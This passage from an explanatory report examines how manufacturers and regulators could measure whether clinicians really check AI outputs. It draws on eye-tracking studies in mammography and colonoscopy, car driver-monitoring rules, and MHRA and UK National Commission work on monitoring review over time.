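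kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.53, a clinician's result still depends too much on who marked it, so the manufacturer should tighten the scoring rule and try again.

Language models could do the marking more cheaply. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, had two models score 191 short written reflections from 0 to 4. The models' agreement was good, at 0.79 on a similar index, but both may score fluent prose too highly, so clinicians would need to mark a sample as well.

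### Stopping the simulation, and thinking aloud

The engineer Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for aviation in the 1980s. It tests people's situation awareness during a simulated task, whereas written questions come after the decision, when clinicians have had time to reorganize their thinking. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the displays, asks a few short questions and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

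The set-up in Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, would suit this method, though they did not use it. Intensive care doctors examined a mannequin with sepsis, read a vital signs monitor and a paper chart, and then saw an AI's recommended doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe. An experimenter could freeze the scene just after the recommendation appears and ask:

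- What is the patient's blood pressure, and is it rising or falling?
- Is the recommended dose too high, too low or reasonable for this patient?
- What will probably happen over the next hour at that dose?

The most informative questions to ask clinicians are about facts that matter to the decision but don't appear on the AI's screen. A doctor who remembers the dose the AI recommended but not the patient's blood pressure can't judge the dose. If the AI drafts an X-ray report, the experimenter could hide the image after the radiologist signs the report and ask about an important finding that the draft left out.

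After the first freeze in SAGAT, participants may start memorising numbers they would normally only glance at. Some runs should have no freeze, so that the experimenter can check whether people behave differently when they expect questions. Experienced clinicians discard details they don't need, so questions about those details will unfairly lower their scores.

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work. Suppose an AI device recommends another half litre of fluid to two doctors. One says, "It's recommending more fluid, but her lungs already sound wet, so I'll give less." The other says, "Half a litre, that seems about right." The first doctor has interpreted the output, compared it with the examination findings and changed the dose. The second may have made the same comparison silently, so saying little is only weak evidence that a doctor's oversight is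 nominal.

Nagendran and colleagues list the drawbacks of thinking aloud: it changes how people approach the task, adds to their mental load, and produces words that someone has to interpret rather than numbers. The first may make the device look better than it is, if people reason more carefully when they have an audience. Since FDA does not accept thinking aloud in the validation test, it is best used in formative studies, where it can show which facts clinicians use and so which questions to ask later.

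### Asking clinicians how engaged they were

A questionnaire costs less than any of these methods. *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (Fischer and Schraffenberger, 2025) proposes one for users of decision-support systems. It describes three phases of building the scale: collecting possible questions, constructing and pre-testing the scale, and checking that it is reliable and valid. The paper reports on only the first phase.

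They draw on seven existing scales:

- a 14-item questionnaire on reflective thinking in work with AI, itself not validated;
- two scales of students' cognitive engagement, one about their use of technology and one about their study strategies;
- two scales from medical decision-making, on confidence and on readiness to choose a treatment;
- a 23-item scale of medical students' ability to reflect;
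- a general scale of people's sense of control over their actions.

From these, Fischer and Schraffenberger adapt items such as "The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation" (DSS means decision-support system) and "I feel in control of the decision." They prefer the "helped me to" wording because they want the scale to show how well a system supports thinking. A regulator would care more about "I evaluated the recommendation", but a clinician can easily claim this. Fischer and Schraffenberger recognise that an overconfident user could score well on the confidence items without engaging, and they want items on reflection and alternatives to offset this.

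Lau and colleagues have taken a scale through all three phases, but it is for the general public. Its 13 items measure a person's usual tendency to verify AI output, learn how AI works and reflect on its effects. In their last study, 191 people judged whether 12 statements from a chatbot were true. People who scored higher on the scale did better, but their scores explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy. A relationship this weak may be enough for comparing large groups but is far too weak for certifying an individual doctor.

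Studies of clinicians give further reason for doubt. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a blood pressure drug for 16 patients. They sometimes saw an AI's suggested doses, and sometimes an explanation as well. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the suggestions. The general enthusiasm for AI they reported beforehand barely predicted this either.

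This is weaker evidence against self-report than it looks, because a doctor might rate an explanation as useful for revealing a bad suggestion, and then not follow the suggestion. The same team's 2024 simulation avoids this problem by comparing the ratings with how often doctors looked at each explanation. It again found no correlation, but only 19 doctors took part. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment felt confident while missing defects, which is also evidence against self-report.

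*PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-check for people who use AI, acknowledges that someone whose habits of critical thinking have decayed may also have lost the ability to notice. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a study of software engineers, notes that imperfect memory also makes survey answers less reliable, especially when the survey comes long after the event. Questionnaires can still help a manufacturer find out that clinicians feel rushed or can't follow the display, but they shouldn't count as proof that anyone checked the output.

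### From understanding to a busy day

Like conventional knowledge questions, comprehension tests show only that clinicians *can* interpret the output, in a quiet room, when someone has asked them to.

After asking clinicians about a device's weaknesses, a manufacturer can use a simulated shift to test whether they apply that knowledge under pressure. Suppose 36 of 40 radiologists correctly say that a device tends to miss nodules behind the heart. Some weeks later, each of the 36 works through a long, busy list that includes one nodule the device has missed there, and 15 of them find it. If 30 of 36 similar radiologists find the same nodule when reading without the AI, neither ignorance nor lack of skill explains most of the misses. Many of the radiologists apparently did not search behind the heart, a problem that the 90% pass rate on the questions would not have revealed.

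Justifications need a similar check, because a clinician can accept the AI's answer first and then come up with good reasons for it. Planting errors in the output can reveal this. If the device marks a nodule where there is none, and the radiologist writes that it has an irregular edge, the reasons came from the mark, not the image. Asking for reasons before showing the output would prevent this but, like asking for a first judgement, may prompt thinking that wouldn't otherwise happen. The randomised comparison suggested for first judgements would also measure this effect.

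## Eye tracking as evidence of attention

Radiologists who know that a device tends to miss nodules behind the heart may still miss one there themselves. They may not have searched the area, or they may have looked at the nodule and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The report would be the same in either case, but an eye tracker could show whether they had looked at the nodule.

### How researchers turn gaze into numbers

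*AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a typical eye tracker. A small device in front of the screen shines two infrared lights at the radiologist's eyes, a camera captures the reflections, and software calculates which point on the screen the radiologist is looking at. Doctors who work away from a desk can wear tracking glasses.

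Eyes move across a picture in jumps, and each stop between jumps is a fixation. Researchers draw regions of interest on the image, such as an outline around a tumour, and calculate:

- fixation time, the total time the reader's eyes rested on the region;
- time to first fixation, meaning how soon the reader first looked there;
- coverage, the share of the whole image that lay close to at least one fixation.

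If the software also logs when each AI mark appeared, researchers can tell whether the reader first looked at the region before or after it was marked.

Coverage depends on what counts as "close". People see detail best at the centre of their gaze but can notice things some way out, within an area that researchers call the useful field of view. Researchers commonly treat this area as a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees, or about 2.6 cm on a screen 60 cm away. *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites older chest X-ray research in which readers detected nodules well up to 3.5 degrees from a fixation. A 3.5-degree radius would nearly double the area of each circle. A reader with 11% coverage may therefore have seen something in the other 89%. Coverage is mainly useful for comparing readings that researchers analysed in the same way.

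### Mammograms with and without AI

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years' experience. Each read the mammograms of 150 women, 75 of whom had cancer, both unaided and with Transpara, a commercial AI product. Transpara gave each examination a risk category, and the radiologists could switch on marks showing suspicious regions, each scored from 1 to 100.

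| | Unaided | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random woman without it. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. By this measure, only the first, fifth and sixth rows show a clear change. With the AI, radiologists were better at telling women with cancer from women without it, looked at cancers for a second longer and looked at about a seventh less of the breast.

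Gommers and colleagues conclude that the search became more efficient. They also wrote that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" with the AI (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025), which is also consistent with the figures.

The case for efficiency is reasonable. According to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the study, radiologists tended to cover more of the breast before they switched on the marks than afterwards. This suggests that many searched for themselves first, although a shorter second look would cover less anyway. If the marks had been leading readers to the cancers, time to first fixation would probably have fallen, but it did not. The AI also deserved a good deal of trust, because it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help, as Jeremy Wolfe points out in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists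 focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

The study can't settle the matter, because the AI was so accurate. When an AI misses few cancers, readers have few chances to miss one by following it, and averages over 150 women mostly reflect cases in which following the AI was safe. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases. They would read a cancer just as quickly if the AI gave it a low score.

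AI can also widen the search. In a chest X-ray pilot, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw boxes around suspected lesions took longer and covered more of the lungs. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure the effect of its own device, with the display that customers will use.

### Looking without seeing

Radiologists can look directly at something and not notice it. Wolfe and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 24 radiologists searched a lung scan for nodules, and 83% failed to report a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Most of those who missed it had looked at it or close to it.

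Researchers sort missed lesions into three kinds by whether, and for how long, the reader looked at them. In a search error, the reader never looked at the lesion. In a recognition error, the reader looked at it for less than about half a second, and in a decision error, the reader looked at it for longer but did not report it. When Wolfe's team tracked 17 radiologists looking for masses in 80 mammograms, 25% of misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 50% were decision errors, so readers had looked at three-quarters of the masses they missed.

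A fixation on a tumour is therefore weak evidence that the radiologist assessed it. If the radiologist never fixated near it, that is much stronger evidence that they did not assess it, at least when the tumour is too faint to see with peripheral vision.

Coverage is also a doubtful measure. Wolfe's team found no evidence that radiologists covered too little of the image when they missed a mass. The radiologists worked without AI, and each reading ended as soon as they clicked on a finding, so the result may not apply to a full screening examination. But it is a reason not to treat the fall in coverage from 11.1% to 9.5% as harmful in itself.

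### Efficient guidance or surrendered judgement

The most useful cases are those the AI gets wrong, especially cancers it fails to mark. Taib and colleagues included 14 such cancers in the British mammography study, in which they tracked the eyes of ten readers. On these cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened in some cases, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. In their conference abstract, Taib and colleagues reported this for healthy women with false marks, but AuntMinnie, describing the later journal article, reported it for the missed cancers.

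These changes are tiny compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Over a 25-second reading, the drop in the fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation. A manufacturer that monitored only average gaze could easily miss a serious loss of vigilance.

Looking at the missed cancers one by one would be more informative. Suppose readers see 100 cancers that the AI has not marked. They find 71 unaided and 39 with the AI, as in the British study, and their unaided misses divide in the proportions that Wolfe's team found. The other two columns are invented, and show two ways in which the extra 32 misses could come about:

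| | Unaided | With AI, if readers stop searching | With AI, if readers look but don't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 71 | 39 | 39 |
| Missed, never looked at | 7 | 39 | 7 |
| Missed after a brief look | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Missed after a longer look | 15 | 15 | 47 |

Accuracy is identical in the last two columns, but the remedies differ. If readers have stopped searching, the manufacturer could hold back the marks until readers have examined the whole image. If readers look at the cancer for a second or two and still don't report it, more searching won't help. They may be taking the lack of a mark to mean that the spot is harmless. Recording their judgement before they see the marks would test this.

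*Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports no significant difference between aided and unaided reading in the three kinds of error in the Gommers study. This is mildly reassuring, but sensitivity was above 80%, so there were few missed cancers to classify, and even fewer that the AI had also missed.

Researchers could also show half of the readers using the AI a mammogram with the correct mark, and the other half the same mammogram without it. If the readers who aren't shown the mark look at the cancer less often than unaided readers do, they are relying on the AI to tell them where to look. Efficient guidance should reduce the time readers spend on healthy tissue without making them less likely to look at unmarked cancers.

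Coverage also needs the same validation as any other measure of engagement. If the readers whose coverage falls most when they use the AI aren't the ones who miss the most AI errors, coverage reflects reading style rather than engagement, and the manufacturer shouldn't set a minimum for it.

### Gaze during colonoscopy

*The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022) tested GI Genius, the device for which FDA issued its classification order on lesion detectors. Ten novices and 11 experienced staff wore eye-tracking glasses and watched 29 short colonoscopy recordings twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's boxes and once without. Seventeen recordings contained a polyp, and in the other 12 the software drew only false boxes.

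The software detected polyps in a median of 1.16 seconds. Participants took 2.97 seconds without it and 2.90 with it, and found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way. With the software they mistook normal bowel for a polyp more often, in a median of six recordings instead of four. Their eyes also travelled less, by about 7% overall and 11% in the recordings without polyps. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants were waiting for a box to appear, which might be efficient but could lead them to miss a polyp that the software also misses. The study can't show how often that happens, since participants found nearly all the polyps with or without help.

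The participants were also not steering the camera, but data from real procedures are starting to appear. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (2025) includes 43 live segments with AI and 37 without.

The best evidence that gaze matters in live colonoscopy comes from EYE-SIGHT, a Japanese trial that did not use AI detection. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes the trial, in which 18 doctors examined 400 patients. In half of the procedures, an eye tracker sounded a high tone when the doctor looked at the outer part of the screen and a low tone when they did not. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 53.3% of patients examined with the tones and 39.2% of the others, and the procedures with tones did not take significantly longer.

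The doctors knew when they were getting feedback, so they may simply have tried harder. But extra effort in general would probably have helped all of them, and only those who had seldom looked at the edges before improved. The tones did not increase detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind. Even so, the trial provides evidence that changing where doctors look changes what they find, which the mammography studies do not. It is not yet known whether such tones would also counteract a narrower search caused by AI.

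### Pupil size, brain activity and other signals

Pupils widen when people think hard, but also when they are excited or the light dims. The brain's electrical activity, which electroencephalography (EEG) records through electrodes on the scalp, varies with mental effort and drowsiness. Heart rate and sweating mostly follow arousal.

None of these signals can distinguish the effort of checking an AI's output from the effort of using a clumsy menu. Pupil size is especially hard to interpret in radiology, because looking from a dark X-ray to a bright page of text narrows the pupils whatever the reader is thinking. The clinical research seems to be mostly small studies of workload and fatigue, and there appears to be no good evidence that any of these signals predicts whether a clinician will catch an AI's error. They might help detect drowsiness at the end of a night shift, but they can't show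 that an alert radiologist is judging the case independently.

### What regulators require in cars

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving cars that can steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible for everything the car does. It addresses the same concern as automation bias, that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less.

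The regulation defines driver disengagement in mental terms, as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. But the car has to detect physical signs. It counts a driver as disengaged if their hands are off the wheel, or if their eyes or head point away from every area relevant to driving. The manufacturer specifies those areas, which exclude the dashboard.

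In the original version, a car travelling above 10 km/h has to respond to a driver who keeps looking away within these limits:

| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Told the driver to take over control |
| 18 | Begun its response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a stop |

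At 100 km/h, a car travels half a kilometre in 18 seconds. If this happens more than once, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip. A driver counts as visually engaged again after looking back for long enough in the circumstances, and for at least 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers also have to deal with drivers who keep glancing away.

The introduction to the UNECE regulation states that monitoring detects physical signs and is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement." A driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else therefore passes the monitoring check.

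Public evidence that the rules secure attention also seems thin. At a UN working party in January 2026, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked whether anything demonstrated that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The head of the task force replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety faults. The working party's chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. The regulators may have had other evidence, but that exchange does not suggest they had much. The working party still sent the proposal under discussion to a vote. It would let cars omit the request to keep hands on the wheel in some phases, and so rely more on eye monitoring.

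### What differs in diagnosis

Looking away from the road is dangerous in itself, so a car can treat it as a failure without knowing what the driver is thinking. A radiologist may look away from the image for a good reason, such as to read the patient's history. A radiologist who looks at the image but accepts any AI output is more worrying. A driver can see in a 200-millisecond glance that the car ahead is braking, but in mammography a look that short at a missed tumour counts as a recognition error.

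A car maker can also say in advance where a driver should look. Nobody can do this for an unmarked cancer on a mammogram without first finding the cancer. And a driver usually sees the result of a lapse within seconds, whereas a radiologist may not learn of one for months, if ever.

Detecting gross disengagement is the part of the car rules that transfers best to medical devices. A reporting tool could refuse a signature on an AI-drafted X-ray report if the radiologist's eyes had never rested on the X-ray. Eye tracking would give stronger evidence of attention than viewing times from software logs. The check would stop a radiologist who reads only the draft, but a radiologist could still pass it by glancing at the image.

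### Staff privacy

Gaze recordings can reveal how fast someone works, when they tire and perhaps signs of an eye or nerve disease. They could also become evidence in court. If a radiologist missed a cancer, for example, the patient's lawyer could use a recording showing that the radiologist had looked at it for two seconds.

Rules for cars offer one model for protecting privacy. UNECE requires manufacturers to tell drivers how the system manages privacy. A European text on driver-distraction warnings, available from the Council of the EU, goes further. It forbids the warning system from identifying the driver and allows it to record and retain only the data it needs to work, within a closed loop.

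A colonoscopy tracker that sounds a tone and then discards the data could meet the same standard. Researchers running a validation study have to link each clinician's gaze to their answers, so they cannot meet it. They can still replace names with code numbers, delete the eye video once they have calculated the fixations, and give the employer only group results. Participants should also be free to refuse, which is hard to guarantee when their manager is asking.

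Routine tracking of named staff is much harder to justify because nobody has yet shown that a gaze score predicts missed AI errors. It could also make the scores less reliable, since radiologists who know that the hospital ranks them by how much of each image they look at can sweep their eyes across every image without thinking about it. Some staff who wear spectacles could also be at a disadvantage. In the German colonoscopy study, the tracking glasses failed for 4 of the 21 participants because their own spectacles interfered.

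## Monitoring review and skill over months of use

Eye tracking suits a study of a few dozen readers over a few sessions, but reliance on a device can take months to develop. Over that time, a manufacturer mostly has to use what the software already records, such as how long a draft stayed open and what the clinician changed in it. These data are easy to collect, but nobody designed them to measure engagement, and most of these measures can fall for good reasons as well as bad ones.

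### What the British regulator found

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, has studied the problem in its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where manufacturers and the regulator try out existing rules on new products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that adequate human oversight may look different at different points in a device's life, and that treating oversight as a "fixed" safety control may be a mistake, because people may check a tool less as they get used to it and find it reliable.

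One of the seven products, TORTUS, listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Its precision in real-world use was 0.989. Precision normally means the share of a system's output that is correct, so it doesn't measure what a note leaves out. If the unit is a single statement, each note contains 30 statements and errors fall at random, about 28% of notes would contain at least one error. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would then sign five or six that contain errors. The same doctor would read about 90 correct statements for every wrong one, which gives them little reason to keep checking.

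It also may not reveal when a note goes beyond its purpose. TORTUS's testing found possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails, and in about 20% with them. For example, a tool meant only for documentation can produce what amounts to a diagnosis. A doctor checking the note for transcription mistakes might well miss it.

All of these figures describe the software. The idea that doctors relax their review came from delegates at MHRA's workshops. The concern is plausible, especially given the experiments with planted errors, but the programme report includes no measurements of whether anyone's review became less careful.

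The same is true of the second text tool, NHS Safe Summarisation, which uses a large language model to summarise a patient's records for clinicians. They can edit the summary, add information and rate its quality. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which covers a meeting on 11 February 2026 and is explicitly not an MHRA policy position, reports that delegates questioned whether this review would remain a reliable safeguard as users grew more confident. They attributed over-reliance to the system, the workplace and time pressure rather than to failings of individual doctors. They also agreed that manufacturers are responsible for designs that support real review rather than a nominal human in the loop.

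The plan for updating Safe Summarisation shows how easily monitoring can leave out the clinician. The manufacturer tracks the summaries for invented content, support in the source records and completeness, and blocks a planned change if it fails the checks. These are sensible measures, but none of them would show that doctors had stopped reading the summaries.

### Reducing review on purpose

DeepX Health's software helps to triage skin lesions suspected of being cancer, using images taken in pharmacies, and a clinician confirms the output. The company asked whether it could reduce that confirmation in stages under a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get certain changes agreed in advance and then make them without a new assessment each time.

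Delegates thought that reducing oversight was more likely to count as a significant change, but they did not settle how to classify it. MHRA observes that removing a clinician's confirmation can alter a device's risks, and even its classification, without any change to the model. By contrast, the algorithm in FDA's lesion detector improves while the interface stays the same.

The evidence for each reduction in review would be hard to interpret. Suppose clinicians confirm 98 of every 100 outputs and overrule two. The software may have been right 98 times, with clinicians catching both errors, or right 94 times, with clinicians catching two of six errors. A company that took the low override rate as proof that review was unnecessary could be removing it because clinicians were no longer catching errors reliably.

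To tell these apart, the company needs correct answers from another source. Biopsies supply them for lesions that doctors remove, but a lesion that the software and the clinician both call harmless may never be biopsied. A dermatologist would have to assess a random sample of those lesions without seeing the earlier answers. If the company does reduce confirmation, it should keep sending a random share of cases to clinicians, because otherwise it loses much of the information it would need to recognize that it should reverse the change.

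Delegates at the MHRA workshop warned that a series of small adjustments to an output's wording or how it fits into the workflow could gradually change how far a clinician exercises independent judgement, even though each adjustment might be too minor to need assessment. They suggested that manufacturers track the cumulative effect and decide in advance when it calls for reassessment.

### What falling figures can mean

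Workshop participants discussed three signals that software can log: review time, edit depth (how much of a draft the clinician changes) and feedback rate (how often clinicians rate or comment on an output). The override rate and the disagreement rate (the share of cases in which the clinician's first judgement differs from the AI's answer) are also useful. A manufacturer can calculate the disagreement rate only if the device records the clinician's first judgement.

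| Signal that falls | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Practice, shorter notes or a clearer layout | Clinicians skim or sign unread | Compare notes of similar length and type |
| Edit depth | The drafts have improved | Clinicians leave errors in | Count the errors left in signed notes |
| Feedback rate | Clinicians are tired of rating things | Clinicians no longer notice faults | See whether they still correct known errors |
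| Override rate | The AI makes fewer errors | Clinicians defer to it | Separate right outputs from wrong ones |
| Disagreement rate | The cases have become easier | Clinicians enter a first judgement without thinking | Compare with an independent reader |

Review time needs the most adjustment. Suppose a doctor takes 160 seconds to review a long note and 80 seconds to review a short one. At launch, half the notes are long, so the average is 120 seconds. The hospital then extends the tool to routine follow-up appointments, and now only a fifth of the notes are long. The average falls to 96 seconds, a drop of 20%, although the doctor reviews every note as slowly as before.

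Comparing notes of the same length removes this effect. It also allows a more informative check of whether review time still depends on the note. Two doctors might each have cut their average review time to 75 seconds on an even mix of long and short notes. One now spends 50 seconds on short notes and 100 on long ones, so this doctor has become quicker but still seems to respond to each note. The other spends 75 seconds on every note. The second pattern deserves a closer look, though it might only mean that the doctor always reads the same section, such as the treatment plan, and skips the rest.

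Edit depth makes sense only beside a count of errors. To get one, auditors take a random sample of notes and compare both the draft and the signed version with a recording of the consultation. Here are some invented results per 100 notes:

| | Errors in the drafts | Errors the doctors corrected | Errors left in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 30 | 24 (80%) | 6 |
| Later: better drafts, same review | 15 | 12 (80%) | 3 |
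| Later: same drafts, weaker review | 30 | 12 (40%) | 18 |
| Later: better drafts, weaker review | 15 | 6 (40%) | 9 |

The second and third rows show the same number of corrections, half as many as at launch. A log of edits would look the same for both, but one leaves six times as many errors in patients' records as the other. In the last row, the software makes half as many errors as at launch, yet nine remain in the records instead of six. A manufacturer that monitored only the quality of the software's drafts would report this as an improvement.

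Such an audit has to be fairly large. At TORTUS's precision, and with 30 statements per note, 100 notes would contain about 33 errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall from 80% to 60% in the share of errors that doctors correct, the audit needs about 80 errors in each period, or roughly 250 notes at launch and another 250 later. It needs more notes if a few careless doctors account for most of the missed errors, and many more if it counts only serious errors, which should mostly be its focus. MHRA advises planning the monitoring around the type and severity of errors as well as their frequency. The hospital also has to keep some recordings, with patients' agreement, because an auditor cannot tell what was said from a note that may be wrong.

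The override rate and the disagreement rate are most useful together. Suppose that at launch doctors' first judgements differ from the AI's answer in 10 cases out of 100, and the doctors keep their own answer in 6 of those 10. A year later, they still disagree in 10 cases out of 100 but keep their own answer in only 2. Since the disagreement rate hasn't changed, overrides have fallen because the doctors give way more readily, not because the AI agrees with them more often. That is good if they have learned when the AI is right, but bad if they have merely stopped questioning it. As with the reliance scores described earlier, telling which has happened requires knowing the correct answers.

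The feedback rate is probably the weakest of the five measures. Ratings take effort and rarely benefit the person who gives them, so they are likely to fall after the first few weeks even if people keep reading carefully. A sudden fall in one department might still be worth investigating.

### Setting a baseline and testing the signals

A manufacturer needs figures for all these signals from the start of use, since nobody can recover them later. The first two weeks alone are a poor baseline because clinicians are still learning the screen, some check everything out of curiosity, and others have not yet worked out how to edit. A manufacturer could record from the first day but take the baseline from, say, the third to the eighth week. Waiting much longer risks setting the baseline after clinicians have already relaxed.

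The log should also record the dates of software updates. If edits fall sharply on the day a new model arrives and then stay level, the likely reason is better drafts. A gradual decline over months with no update is more likely to be habituation, though growing skill with the tool would also produce it. Introducing the device at different hospitals in different months helps distinguish habituation from seasonal effects, because a winter rush should affect all the hospitals at once, while habituation should follow each hospital's starting date.

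None of this shows that the signals are valid measures of engagement. MHRA describes review time and edit depth only as potential indirect indicators, and the workshop account adds that many other things influence how clinicians behave. There seems to be no published study showing that doctors miss more errors after they start reviewing AI-drafted notes faster or editing them less. In the mammography eye-tracking results, the British readers' average gaze hardly changed while their sensitivity fell by 32 points, so a cruder record, such as how long a window stayed open, could miss a similar loss.

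A manufacturer could run the missing test with the audit already described. For each doctor, it would calculate the change in review time for notes of equal length and the change in the share of errors corrected. If the doctors whose review time fell most also now leave the most errors, review time is worth monitoring. If the two are unrelated, the manufacturer should stop using review time as a safety signal and continue the audits. It would need to repeat the test for each kind of product, because a quick glance means something different for a two-line message than for a discharge summary. The manufacturer could also check the signals with planted errors, which the next section covers, without waiting for natural mistakes.

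Until someone has done this work, it is reasonable to use a falling signal to prompt an audit. Using it to judge an individual doctor would be unfair and would encourage doctors to leave notes open longer.

### Who will require this monitoring

MHRA's programme report recommends that the agency consider guidance on when human oversight is meaningful, how to demonstrate it and how to tell when its effectiveness changes. It suggests that manufacturers validate their oversight arrangements for each product and setting, then use post-market surveillance to monitor whether oversight remains meaningful. Behavioural signals may also help with this monitoring, particularly where manufacturers count human review as a risk control. The report also recommends that Approved Bodies, the organisations that assess higher-risk devices before sale, consider how to evaluate oversight throughout a product's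 life.

These proposals are not legal duties. Under Great Britain's post-market surveillance rules, which the government strengthened in 2024, manufacturers are already expected to monitor devices actively. But according to the programme report, the requirements are currently designed for discrete, detectable changes in performance, and identifiable incidents typically trigger action. If clinicians gradually review outputs less carefully, this produces no incident until an error gets through. Even then it may not produce one, because the record will show that a doctor approved the output.

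The medical device rules do not cover some of the most widely discussed tools. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes recent MHRA guidance on voice tools, under which products intended only to transcribe, summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices. Such a product is described on the assumption that a clinician will review its output, but the device rules do not require its maker to find out whether this happens.

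On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that MHRA had set up a year earlier, published a broader set of recommendations for a future regulatory framework. The government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), says the main recommendations include continuous monitoring of devices in use and staged authorisation, in which a new model starts under close supervision and gains fuller approval as it is shown to perform well.

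That announcement lists "meaningful human oversight" as a condition of public support for AI, along with strong safety standards and openness about when AI is in use. The Commission had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and 78 members of the public in separate workshops also identified human oversight as a critical condition. But public support for oversight doesn't show how a manufacturer could prove that it works. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), by HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in England's health service, welcomes the recommendation closest to that question. It calls for MHRA to guide manufacturers on human factors during the development, design and testing of AI devices. As HSSIB describes it, this covers the period before sale, when over-reliance has had little time to develop.

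Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists others of the 44 recommendations that could help indirectly, including clearer ways to report and share information on performance (number 18), contracts that allocate risk controls between manufacturers and hospitals (28) and staff training (33). The contracts may matter most for log signals. The manufacturer usually designs the log, but the hospital holds the patient records and employs the doctors, so neither can audit signed notes without the other. A contract could state who samples the notes, who pays and what happens when the share of corrected errors drops.

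The Commission also recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI's mistakes, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing legal claims, agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. Log data could be used against a doctor by showing that they signed a note after three seconds, or in their defence by showing that the hospital had scheduled too many patients for anyone to have read the notes.

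The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports, and MHRA opened applications for the third phase of the AI Airlock. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists the ten priorities in MHRA's response, which include stronger checks after sale, risk controls for real-world use and workforce training. The response does not immediately change the law. MHRA has yet to write the guidance that will probably determine whether "continuous monitoring" covers the clinician's review or only the model's accuracy.

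### The Polish colonoscopy study

Logs record what clinicians do with the device switched on, so they don't show whether those clinicians could still do the work without it. This matters for engagement because a doctor who has lost some skill at finding polyps will catch fewer of the ones a device misses, however hard they try.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for such a loss at four centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI for detecting polyps as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help, so the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed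 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

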